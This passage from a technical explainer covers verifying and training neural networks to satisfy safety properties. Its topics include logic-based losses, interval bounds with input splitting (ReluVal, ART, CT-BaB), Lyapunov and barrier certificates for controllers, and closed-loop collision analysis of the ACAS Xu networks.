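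| | QLL | 86.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Top class, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | none | 97.6 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6 | 92.3–94.7 | 0.2–0.3 | 0 | 0.2–0.5 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

For the top-class property on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, verified satisfaction was 23.2% with QLL and zero with DL2.

The threshold property contains no "and" or "or", so the only difference between QLL and DL2 on this property is that QLL builds a margin once a comparison holds. A loss based on signal temporal logic, which also keeps the sign of the comparison, gave exactly the same results as QLL. The rise in verified satisfaction from 24% to 93% is therefore explained by the margin rather than the new "and" and "or".

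The top-class property joins nine comparisons with "and". QLL also did much better on this property than signal temporal logic, which reached zero verified satisfaction. Results varied widely between runs, though. QLL's 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2's adversarial satisfaction of 70.4% has one of 34.0 points. A single run per setting, as in the drone experiment, is therefore weak evidence.

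### From epsilon-balls to a fixed region

These image results concern epsilon-balls, so they do not show how likely training on a fixed box is to end in a proof. A verified rate of 46% is the share of many small regions where a proof succeeded, but property 3 covers a single box, and a network either satisfies it there or does not. A proof for that box covers every encounter inside it, whereas proofs for 500 test images do not cover future images.

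MNIST and ACAS Xu properties also differ in difficulty. An MNIST image has 784 inputs and an ACAS Xu encounter has five, so random starts cover a small ACAS Xu box far better and a verifier can cut the box into pieces. But an epsilon-ball has a labelled example at its centre, so the ordinary loss already pushes the network towards the right answer there, which it doesn't do in a box without data.

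The flat-loss problem does carry over, because it depends on the loss and not on the region. Training on a larger region than the one to be verified probably still helps too. The MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.4 satisfied the property on at least 99% of the images at ε = 0.1. In the QLL experiments, halving the ball after training raised verified satisfaction for the top-class property from 46.0% to 88.2%. An engineer could widen the property 3 box during training and verify only the original box, as long as the postcondition still makes sense in the added margin.

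### The cost in accuracy

Training on the property lowered accuracy in most of these experiments, by amounts that depended on the property. In the poster's experiment, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.1% with DL2 and to 94.9% with fuzzy logic. When the same researchers trained networks to keep every class probability within 0.1 of its original value, accuracy fell by six to eight points on MNIST and 11 to 15 on Fashion-MNIST. Training on a rule about groups of similar traffic signs lowered accuracy by less than one point.

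The choice of loss also affects accuracy. In an MNIST experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, DL2 and fuzzy logic both reached 92% adversarial satisfaction, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2 and to 86.3% with fuzzy logic. They chose the best of the last ten epochs using the test images, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

QLL raised verified satisfaction with a comparatively small loss of accuracy, at most 1.5 points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, verified satisfaction of a rule separating clothing from footwear was 97.4% with QLL's softest setting, against 31.0% with DL2, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.4%.

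### Measuring how much of a region fails

Verified satisfaction treats a network that fails on a thousandth of a box like one that fails on half of it. Probabilistic verification distinguishes them by computing guaranteed bounds on the probability that a random input satisfies the property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes normally distributed inputs and splits the input space into boxes. A verifier marks each box as safe, unsafe or undecided, and the method repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on satisfaction, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. With a uniform distribution over a fixed region, the same sums would bound the share of its volume that satisfies the property.

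They tested nine ACAS Xu networks. For N2,2 (previous advisory weak left, τ of 1 second), the probability of satisfying the property is between 0.924 and 0.992, so the network violates it on 0.8% to 7.6% of the distribution. The computation took four minutes on a graphics processor. They call this property 2 and say that COC must not have the lowest score, but in Katz and colleagues' property 2 COC must not have the highest score, so it is unclear which requirement the figures measure.

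Random sampling estimates the same quantity with less computation, but it gives statistical confidence instead of a guarantee. If 64 random inputs all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. If a million all pass, that limit falls to three in a million, and testing that many is practical for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu. Neither method removes the remaining counterexamples, and real encounters may cluster where the network fails.

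## Training against bounds that cover a whole region

A PGD search may miss the worst violation in a region, so a loss of zero on the sampled inputs shows only that those inputs satisfy the property. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the violation across the whole region and adjusts the weights to lower it. A bound of zero proves that the property holds for every input in the region.

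But the bound may be much too high. A network that satisfies its property can still have a positive bound, and training then changes its weights unnecessarily.

### Interval arithmetic on a tiny network

The simplest upper bound comes from interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation. The program starts with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every input and carries both through the network layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and constants b, Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, gives the rule

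new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU is applied to each bound separately. The whole calculation takes only a few times as long as running the network once, and a training program can compute how the final bounds change with each weight.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, use a small steering network as an example. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, from 4 to 6, and the intruder's angle y, from 1 to 5. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x + y), and the network outputs the first value minus the second. The property requires the output to be at most 20 for every input in these ranges.

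| Part of the box | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output, interval bounds | Output, true range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 | 6 to 16 |
| y from 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 | 6 to 12 |
| y from 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 | 10 to 16 |

The bounds for the whole box allow an output of 22, so they do not prove the property. No input in the box produces 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5 and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs, which Wang and colleagues call the dependency problem.

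Splitting the box in half along y proves the property, since neither half allows an output above 20. Splitting along x would give upper bounds of 20 and 21, which is not enough. ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' verifier, chooses which input to split by multiplying the steepest possible slope of the output in each input by the width of that input's range. Here x scores 1 × 2 = 2 and y scores 2 × 4 = 8, so it splits y.

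Wang and colleagues also prove that the excess width of the bounds shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces. Splitting the region finely enough therefore proves any property that holds with some margin, although this can take a very large number of pieces. In the earlier example of a network with a narrow peak that reaches 2 between 0.700 and 0.702, interval arithmetic over all inputs from 0 to 1 gives an upper bound of 1,196.

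### Why small balls need no splitting

At the centre of the steering network's box, x = 5 and y = 3, the output is 11. Within an epsilon-ball of radius 0.1 around that point, interval arithmetic allows the output to vary by 0.7 in either direction, while the true variation is 0.3. Over the whole box, interval arithmetic allows 11 and the true variation is 5. Both bounds are more than twice as wide as they should be, but the excess of 0.4 for the ball doesn't matter because the output at the centre is 9 below the limit of 20.

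This is why certified training for image classifiers can compute one bound per image and use it directly. Most of this research still concerns such balls. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines interval bounds with a teacher network. It considers only balls measured by the largest change in any coordinate, which it describes as standard in certified training.

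A conditional property may cover a much wider region, such as the box for properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu. The box for property 3 is far smaller and should need less splitting.

Depth makes the problem worse. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 3, a layer can triple the width of the intervals. The seven layers of weights in an ACAS Xu network could then widen them by a factor of 2,187, even though many of the positive and negative contributions cancel out in the true output.

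Other methods track how neurons depend on the inputs. Wang and colleagues carry formulas such as 2x + 3y through the network instead of numbers, which gives the exact range of 6 to 16 in the steering example. This works as long as no ReLU input changes sign within the region. If one does, methods such as DeepPoly enclose the ReLU between two straight lines and continue with the lines. These bounds are tighter but take longer to compute.

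### How ART trains

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, combine such bounds with splitting during training. Their illustration is a driving network that must report, and not ignore, an object in front of the car that is stationary or approaching. The inputs are the object's closing speed, from 0 to 5, and its angle, from 0.5 to 2.5. The hidden neurons are

h₁ = ReLU(speed + 0.5 × angle)

h₂ = ReLU(speed − angle)

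and the scores are h₁ − h₂ for "report" and 0.5h₁ + h₂ for "ignore". In this network the highest score wins. At speed 4 and angle 1, "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25, so the network violates the property.

ART's correctness loss is the distance from the output to the nearest output that the postcondition permits. If the postcondition requires one score to be higher than another, this distance is the wrong score's lead divided by √2, or zero if the right score is ahead. When conditions are joined by "and", ART takes the largest of their distances, and when they are joined by "or", it takes the smallest. The loss for a region is the largest distance among all outputs that the bounds allow. The table gives the lead without dividing by √2.

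| Part of the box | Interval bound on the lead of "ignore" | True worst lead |
|---|---|---|
| whole box | 11.875 | 6.375 |
| speed 0 to 2.5 | 5.625 | 2.625 |
| speed 2.5 to 5 | 9.375 | 6.375 |
| angle 0.5 to 1.5 | 11.625 | 6.375 |
| angle 1.5 to 2.5 | 9.375 | 4.125 |

Splitting along speed lowers the highest bound from 11.875 to 9.375, while splitting along angle lowers it only to 11.625. ART chooses which input to split with nearly the same rule as ReluVal, multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to each input by the width of that input's range. If we add the sizes of the slopes at both ends of each range, speed scores 17.5 and angle 5.5.

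Part of the excess comes from bounding the two scores separately, which uses the highest value of h₁ in one score and its lowest in the other. Bounding the lead as a single quantity, 2h₂ − 0.5h₁, gives 8.875 for the whole box. Enclosing the second ReLU with a straight line, as DeepPoly does, gives 6.375, which is exact. Lin and colleagues use intervals only for the illustration and use DeepPoly in their experiments.

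The training procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the box of each property and split it into smaller pieces. In the experiments this gave up to 5,000 pieces before the first weight update.
2. Compute the correctness loss on every piece, add these losses up, and compute the ordinary loss on the labelled data.
3. Stop if the correctness loss is zero and the data loss is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, add the two losses and change the weights to lower the sum.
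5. Take the pieces with the highest correctness loss (up to 200 in the experiments), split each in half along its highest-scoring input, and return to step 2.

On the driving network, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with the box in 76 pieces.

Step 4 needs no weighting factor, but the balance between the losses shifts as the number of pieces grows. Splitting the driving network's box along speed lowers the bound on each piece but raises the sum of the bounds from 11.875 to 15. With thousands of pieces, the total loss from small violations can outweigh the data loss.

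For property 3 of ACAS Xu, the loss on a piece is the largest amount by which COC could beat all four turns. When each score is bounded by an interval, this is the lowest of the four turns' upper bounds minus COC's lower bound. The loss reaches zero only if one turn beats COC across the whole piece. A network that satisfies the property by advising left in one part of a piece and right in another may still have a positive loss. Smaller pieces solve this, because a different turn can beat COC on each one.

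### What a zero loss guarantees

Lin and colleagues prove that if the correctness loss is zero on every piece, the property holds on the whole region. The bounds enclose every output the network can produce on a piece, zero loss means that every enclosed output meets the postcondition, and the pieces together cover the region. The proof does not depend on the training data or on how the weights were found.

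In the driving example, the loss is zero when the two scores are equal, although the property requires "report" to be strictly higher. "COC is not the lowest score" is also a strict requirement. Adding a small margin to the loss fixes this. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses such a margin.

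The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the result still encloses the true range. Wang and colleagues report that some counterexamples that Reluplex found were false alarms caused by rounding.

### ART on ACAS Xu

Lin and colleagues did not have access to the original training data, so they drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly from the state space and labelled them by running the original networks. The accuracy they report therefore measures agreement with the original network. Training started from the original weights where these were available and ran for at most 100 epochs.

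They divided the 45 networks into 36 with known violations and nine that they considered safe. They used the nine to measure the drop in accuracy, because the labels from an unsafe network may be unsafe.

| Networks | Splitting during training | Proved safe | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | no | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
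| 9 safe | yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
| 9 safe | no | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

With splitting, ART made all 45 networks provably safe, taking an average of 69 seconds each. Without splitting, judging by the success rates, it did so for 34 of the 36 networks in one group and eight of the nine in the other, and accuracy was lower. These results are consistent with the explanation that loose bounds make training adjust the weights to remove violations that do not exist, so the networks fit the data less well.

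The accuracy figures provide little information about small regions such as the property 3 box, because a random test set of this size almost always misses that box. They measure whether training reduced the network's accuracy elsewhere.

The nine "safe" networks must be those with a previous advisory of COC, because Katz and colleagues found no counterexample for any of them. One of them, N1,9, does violate property 7. Most of the nine probably needed no repair, but their mean accuracy still fell by almost four points. Much of that loss may come from training toward weights for which the bounds are tight enough to give a proof.

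Nearly all of the 36 unsafe networks are listed because they violate the questionable property 2. ART guarantees the property as written, whether or not it is correct.

Lin and colleagues also tried training eight of the networks on individual points, using either 5,000 points sampled from the property regions or counterexamples found by ReluVal. Both methods failed to enforce the properties in most cases and sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. These results are evidence against training on a fixed set of points, but they don't show how ART compares with running a new PGD search at every update.

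### ART on collision detection

The second task is to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, given six inputs describing their distances, speeds and directions. It comes with training data and 500 properties. Each property sets a safety margin around a data point, so it resembles an epsilon-ball.

| Network | Properties proved | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 328 of 500 | 99.87% | not given |
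| ART without splitting | 420 of 500 | 86.30% | 419 seconds |
| ART with splitting | 481 of 500 | 96.83% | 583 seconds |

Splitting helped here too, with 61 more properties proved and accuracy more than ten points higher. But the loss never reached zero, and after 100 epochs training had settled in a local minimum with 19 properties unproved. The network may violate some of them, or it may satisfy them all but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

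### Newer work on regions without data points

Several recent methods apply the same idea to regions that an engineer defines. Most come from control, where the inputs are the states of a physical system. Davydov uses interval bounds and splitting during training to prove that a pendulum controller makes all trajectories converge. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) recalculates bounds on the system's reachable states at every training iteration and penalises those that break the safety requirements.

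Kranzlmüller and colleagues train a barrier certificate, a function showing that a system that starts in a given set can never enter an unsafe set. The function must be positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. They bound each requirement with zonotopes and add up the violations. A total of zero proves that all three requirements hold, without a separate verifier.

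The region for the third requirement is the set of states where the network's output is zero, so it changes with every weight update. At each iteration, the program finds it again by splitting the state space and discarding the pieces where the output cannot be zero. The first two requirements keep the region from disappearing, because a continuous function that is positive in one place and negative in another must cross zero on any path between them.

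Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, avoid loose bounds by representing the exact, possibly nonconvex, set of outputs that a ReLU network produces from an input region. Their loss is based on how much the input region would have to shrink for its outputs to only just touch the unsafe set. If the region would have to grow instead, the network is safe. Computing this number exactly involves binary variables, which provide no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation and an exact solver checks the result every five iterations.

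### When the loss does not reach zero

ART's theorem applies only when the loss is zero, and training is not guaranteed to reach zero. The stopping rule requires zero correctness loss and low data loss, and there may be no weights that achieve both.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) proves a partial converse for certificates of stochastic systems. If some weights satisfy all the requirements strictly, the bound-based loss at those weights falls to zero as the region is split into smaller pieces. Splitting can therefore make the bounds tight enough, but gradient descent still has to find the weights. If the paper's algorithm reaches its computing limit without finding a solution, one may still exist.

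Chung and Kousik trained a controller with only three hidden neurons to keep a simple system within a non-convex region. Training took 625 iterations, and it failed when the learning rate was too high or the optimiser was simpler. Methods that correct the output of a finished network, such as the one by Leino and colleagues, do not depend on training to reduce the safety violation to zero.

### Input dimension and network size

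Halving every side of a box produces two pieces with one input, 32 with five and 1,024 with ten. Adaptive splitting grows more slowly because it leaves the easy parts whole. Kong and colleagues split only the pieces with the largest violations and merge neighbouring pieces that satisfy the requirements comfortably. For one family of systems with a growing number of inputs, they report:

| Inputs | Pieces | Time |
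|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

They consider five inputs the practical limit. The ACAS Xu networks also have five inputs, but ART needed at most about 25,000 pieces for each one, because the count depends on the property and the tightness of the bounds as well as the dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that training a quadrotor controller with six inputs took 29 million pieces.

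For ten inputs, Kong and colleagues switch to random sampling and adjust only the last layer. With a million samples, it is nearly certain that the requirements hold on all but about 0.013% of the sampling distribution. This is a much weaker guarantee than a proof for the whole region.

Faster software raises the limit somewhat. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a program that generates bounding code specialised for one network. In tests on safety certificates for control systems, it bounded a median of 6.27 million pieces per second, about five times as many as an established tool, and proved properties that the other tool could not. The tests measured verification of a fixed network, whereas training would also need the gradients of the bounds after each weight update.

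Network size limits the exact method more than the bounding methods. Chung and Kousik's exact method trained a network with ten hidden neurons in 0.08 seconds and one with 240 in 48 seconds. Each iteration on the larger network took about 12 seconds, almost all of it spent computing the gradient. An earlier exact method took 27 minutes with 20 neurons and timed out with 30. ART's entire training run for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden neurons, takes about as long as six of Chung and Kousik's iterations on the 240-neuron network.

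## Safety envelopes for neural controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, and each of its outputs helps determine its next input. The ACAS Xu and drone properties restrict one output at a time, so a controller can satisfy such a property at every step and still steer the system into a dangerous state over time.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study a system small enough to show this by hand. Its state is a single number x, and at each step the controller chooses an output u between −1 and 1. The next state is

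x⁺ = 1.5x + u

Without control, the state grows by half at every step. Suppose an engineer wants the state to stay near zero and writes the property "if x is positive, u is negative, and if x is negative, u is positive". The controller u = −0.4x satisfies this property everywhere, but it makes the next state 1.1x, so the state moves 10% further from zero at each step. Starting from 0.5, it passes 1 after eight steps and 2 after 15. Beyond 2, no permitted output can stop the growth, because the system adds more than 1 at each step and the controller can subtract at most 1.

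### The envelope condition

The system and its controller form a closed loop. The controller reads the state x and outputs u = f(x), and the system moves to the next state h(x, u), where h describes the physics. Together they give a function from each state to the next:

F(x) = h(x, f(x))

A set S of states is a safety envelope if

∀x: x ∈ S ⇒ F(x) ∈ S

This is a conditional property with F in place of f. A program can search or bound F much as it would a slightly longer network. If the system starts in S, the condition keeps it there for one step, and therefore for every later step, so nobody has to simulate long trajectories.

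In the example, let S be the interval from −1 to 1. The condition then requires

−1 − 1.5x ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 − 1.5x

for every x in S, so the permitted outputs depend on the state. At x = 0, any output between −1 and 1 will do. At x = 0.5 the output must be at most 0.25, and at x = 1 it must be between −1 and −0.5.

Some sets cannot be envelopes under any controller, so no training method can find a network that satisfies the condition on them. The engineer could not have used the set from −3 to 3, because a system at 2.5 would move to at least 2.75 and then to at least 3.125, even with the strongest push. The largest possible envelope for this system runs from −2 to 2. An envelope often has to exclude states that are acceptable now but make a later violation unavoidable, such as that of a car travelling fast a few metres from a wall.

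### A function that must decrease

The envelope condition allows the state to settle anywhere in S or never to settle. To make it converge to a target, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. Shi and colleagues write the requirement as

∀x ∈ B: V(x) < ρ ⇒ ( V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B )

where B is a box of states, ρ is a threshold and κ is the minimum rate of decrease. The envelope consists of the states in B with V(x) < ρ, which control engineers call a region of attraction. From any state in it, the next state is in B and has an even lower V, so it is in the envelope too. The requirement x⁺ ∈ B is necessary because the property covers no state outside B.

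The table compares four controllers for the example system, with V = x² and κ = 0.1. The last three columns cover states from −1 to 1.

| Controller | Next state | Always pushes towards zero | Stays between −1 and 1 | x² falls by at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4x | 1.1x | yes | no | no |
| −0.5x | x | yes | yes | no |
| 0.2 − 0.8x | 0.7x + 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| −1.5x, cut off at −1 and 1 | 0 for x between −2/3 and 2/3, otherwise 1.5x − 1 or 1.5x + 1 | yes | yes | yes |

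The third controller pushes x away from zero when x is between 0 and 0.25, but x settles at about 0.67 and never leaves the envelope. The engineer's original property is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for staying in the envelope.

The fourth controller is Calafiore and El Ghaoui's, and a network with two ReLUs can compute it exactly. Starting from x = 1.8, it moves the state to 1.7, 1.55, 1.325, 0.988, 0.481 and then zero. Progress slows near the edge of the largest envelope: one step lowers x² by 75% from x = 1, by 5% from x = 1.9 and not at all from x = 2. With κ = 0.1, the condition holds for states up to about 1.81, and a higher κ would shrink the envelope further.

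### When the precondition contains a learned function

Flinkow and colleagues use preconditions that don't depend on the network, so training cannot change the input region. But the precondition of the Lyapunov condition depends on the Lyapunov function V, which is usually learned together with the controller. Training can then satisfy the condition by raising V until it is below ρ at almost no state.

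With the fourth controller and ρ = 1, the function V = x²/3.24 gives an envelope from −1.8 to 1.8, while V = 1,000,000x² gives one from −0.001 to 0.001. Both satisfy the condition with κ = 0.1. A verifier could prove either one, but the second proof would not cover a system that starts at 0.5.

The loss can also push training in this direction. Shi and colleagues measure the violation at a state x by the smaller of two numbers. The first is ρ − V(x), which is positive inside the envelope. The second is the amount, if any, by which V(x⁺) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), plus the distance by which x⁺ lies outside B. Taking the minimum encodes the condition that x is outside the envelope or the requirements hold.

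For the controller −0.4x with V = x², ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the two numbers at x = 0.5 are 0.75 and 0.08. The second is smaller, so its gradient applies, and training can lower it by strengthening the controller. At x = 0.9 they are 0.19 and 0.25. The first is now smaller, and it does not depend on the controller. The update therefore raises V at 0.9, which moves that state towards the outside of the envelope, even though a stronger controller would have fixed the violation.

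Shi and colleagues counter this with a loss term that enlarges the envelope. At each update, they draw random states from B and compute the share with V(x) < ρ. If the share is below a target, the term penalises states with V above ρ − ε, where ε is a small margin. Otherwise the term is zero. The printed formula penalises V + ρ − ε, which is positive even for states deep inside the envelope, but the text implies V − ρ + ε. The target is the only setting they tuned for each system, and they set it as high as training allowed.

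Unlike a size target, the barrier certificates of Kranzlmüller and colleagues determine which states the envelope contains, because the engineer fixes the starting states and the unsafe states in advance.

### Branch-and-bound training

Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound), treats the controller, the physics and V as one function and computes an upper bound on the violation over each piece of B. As in ART, smaller pieces give tighter bounds. The method starts with a uniform grid of roughly 12,000 to 58,000 pieces. After the first 100 updates, it checks every piece on each pass through the data and halves those whose bound is still positive.

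To split a piece, the program tries a cut along each input and keeps the one that gives the lowest total loss on the two halves. ART instead uses slopes and widths to estimate which cut will help most. The pieces never overlap, and together they always cover B. If a weight update makes the bound positive again on a piece that had already passed, the program splits that piece too.

The loss has three parts:

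1. the bound on the violation, averaged over the pieces;
2. the violation at the worst state that a ten-step PGD search finds in each piece, also averaged and multiplied by 0.0001;
3. the size term.

Shi and colleagues include the second part of the loss to remove most counterexamples early and to ensure that the search can find none in the pieces that remain unproved. Its effect is hard to judge. The violation at any state is at most the bound for its piece, so with a weight of 0.0001 the second part is never more than one ten-thousandth of the first.

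When training ends, up to 6% of the pieces may still lack a proof. A separate verifier then splits these pieces further, and only this final check establishes the guarantee.

The test systems are a pendulum that must swing upright, a vehicle that must follow a path, a pole balanced on a cart, a vertical take-off drone and a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane. In the "output" versions, the controller receives only sensor readings, and a second network estimates the state. The baseline trains on individual counterexamples and verifies afterwards, except in the cart-pole row, where it is an older method of the same kind. The envelope columns give the envelope's volume as a share of B, calculated from the reported volumes and box sizes.

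| System | Inputs | Verification, baseline | Verification, CT-BaB | Envelope, baseline | Envelope, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 42% | 88% |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 33% | 79% |
| Pendulum, output | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 27% | 52% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 51% | 58% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 29% | 39% |
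| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.2 min | 2.7 s | 0.2% | 8.4% |
| Take-off drone | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, output | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.0007% | 0.11% |

CT-BaB produced a larger envelope and a faster proof on every system with a baseline. Its envelope had 16 times the baseline's volume on the six-dimensional quadrotor and 164 times on the eight-dimensional one. Averaged across dimensions, the envelopes were only about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide.

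The last column also shows how much of the box satisfies each property vacuously. On the quadrotor, 99% of the box lies outside the envelope, so the implication is automatically true there. Volume exaggerates this, since the quadrotor's envelope is an ellipsoid, and an ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box fills at most 8% of it. The target for the size term was 10% on the cart-pole, drone and quadrotor systems and between 60% and 90% on the pendulum and path-tracking systems. Path tracking and all the systems with a 10% target ended below their targets, so on these the size term was probably still pulling against the Lyapunov condition when training stopped.

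Faster verification does not always reduce the total time for training and verification. For the six-input quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of eight minutes, and the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the eight-input version, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. That saving depended on the pieces from training, because without them the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Even with them, it had to examine 2.7 billion more pieces.

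The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 in total. The guarantee assumes that the physics is known exactly, and it covers the system only at instants 0.01 or 0.05 seconds apart.

### Certifying a controller after training

Calafiore and El Ghaoui separate the search for a controller from its proof. Their implicit networks compute the hidden values η from a measurement y by solving

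η = φ(Wη + Uy + b)

where φ is an activation function such as ReLU, W and U are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants. The hidden values can depend on each other in a loop, so the equation might have no solution or several. It has exactly one if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1, and the program restores this condition after every update.

The network is first trained on simulated trajectories. Its weights are then fixed, and a solver searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases from every state. This search is a convex problem. If the solver finds no such function, the network can be retrained with a penalty based on the failed certificate. Calafiore and El Ghaoui call the training a heuristic, but the proof does not depend on how training found the weights.

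This certificate covers all states, so training has no envelope to shrink. But no such certificate exists for the one-dimensional system with outputs limited to between −1 and 1, because the state grows without limit from any starting point beyond 2. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore require a separate check on a fixed set. From every state in the set, the output must respect its limits and the next state must also be in the set. Their controller passes on the interval from −1 to 1, where the next state is never further than 0.5 from zero. They warn that clipping the outputs at sampled states during training does not prove that these conditions hold for every state in the set.

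Their controller also performs better than any linear controller that respects the limits. If the starting state is random between −1 and 1, the average of x² after one step is 1/36, compared with at least 1/12 for the linear controllers.

### Systems with random disturbances

Random disturbances can push a system out of a set even if the controller acts correctly, so Kong and colleagues prove a probability instead. The system must reach a goal set before it enters an unsafe set. They learn a function V that must meet four requirements:

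- V is at least 0 everywhere;
- V is at most 1 on the starting states;
- V is at least β on the unsafe states;
- V falls on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set.

For the system to become unsafe, V would have to rise from at most 1 to at least β, even though it falls on average. The probability of this is at most 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal safely.

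Here the learned function appears only in the postconditions. The engineer fixes all four regions, and training cannot shrink any of them. But the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal, whereas an envelope covers all later steps.

Because the controller affects only the fourth requirement, one bound-based loss can train V and the controller together. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems with a required probability of 95%. It took about five minutes for the pendulum, six minutes for a two-dimensional test system and four hours for a chaotic three-dimensional system. A three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight, took 23 hours and required 167,411 pieces. All simulated runs of the trained controllers reached the goal safely, so the 95% bound is probably cautious.

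### ACAS Xu as a closed loop

For ACAS Xu, the state includes the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, as well as the previous advisory, which selects the next network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed encounters at equal altitude, with the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight, and a distance below 500 feet counts as a collision.

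They divided the starting states into 198,764 cells and, for each cell, calculated a set containing every state the aircraft could reach within 20 seconds. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest may also be safe, since the calculated sets are larger than the true ones. They proved safety for only about 75% of the states with intruders approaching from the front left or front right, compared with 85–100% elsewhere. Property 3 concerns intruders straight ahead, which were not the hardest cases.

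Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They calculated which states could lead to a collision one second later, then which states could lead to those, and continued until they found a starting state outside the system's range or no predecessors remained. The states that never lead to a collision form the largest safety envelope for the given controller. To make the calculation possible, they rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight.

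The search found collisions within a minute, and they also happened with the original networks and no rounding. In one, the ownship was flying slowly and turned too late. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back toward a collision. In a third, the intruder's bearing jumped from −π to π a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory changed from weak left to strong right.

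Katz and colleagues had proved properties 3 and 4 on all 42 networks to which they apply, but this did not prevent collisions. Even satisfying all ten properties would not rule out collisions, because each property covers only a single instant. Random testing finds few of the collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes.

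Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding is safe when the ownship's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks without rounding, for which they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Closed-loop safety does not imply the ten properties either. In the model, a controller that always turned early enough would never let a head-on intruder come within 1,800 feet, so it could advise "clear of conflict" in the property 3 box and still be proved safe in closed loop. But if real sensors first detected an intruder at 1,700 feet, the model's assumptions would fail and the controller's output in that box would matter. Property 3 applies regardless of how the two aircraft got there.

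### Trainify

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without examples of correct outputs. Trainify adds verification to this process. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box containing the current state instead of the state itself. All states in a box therefore get the same output, much as with Bak and Tran's rounding.

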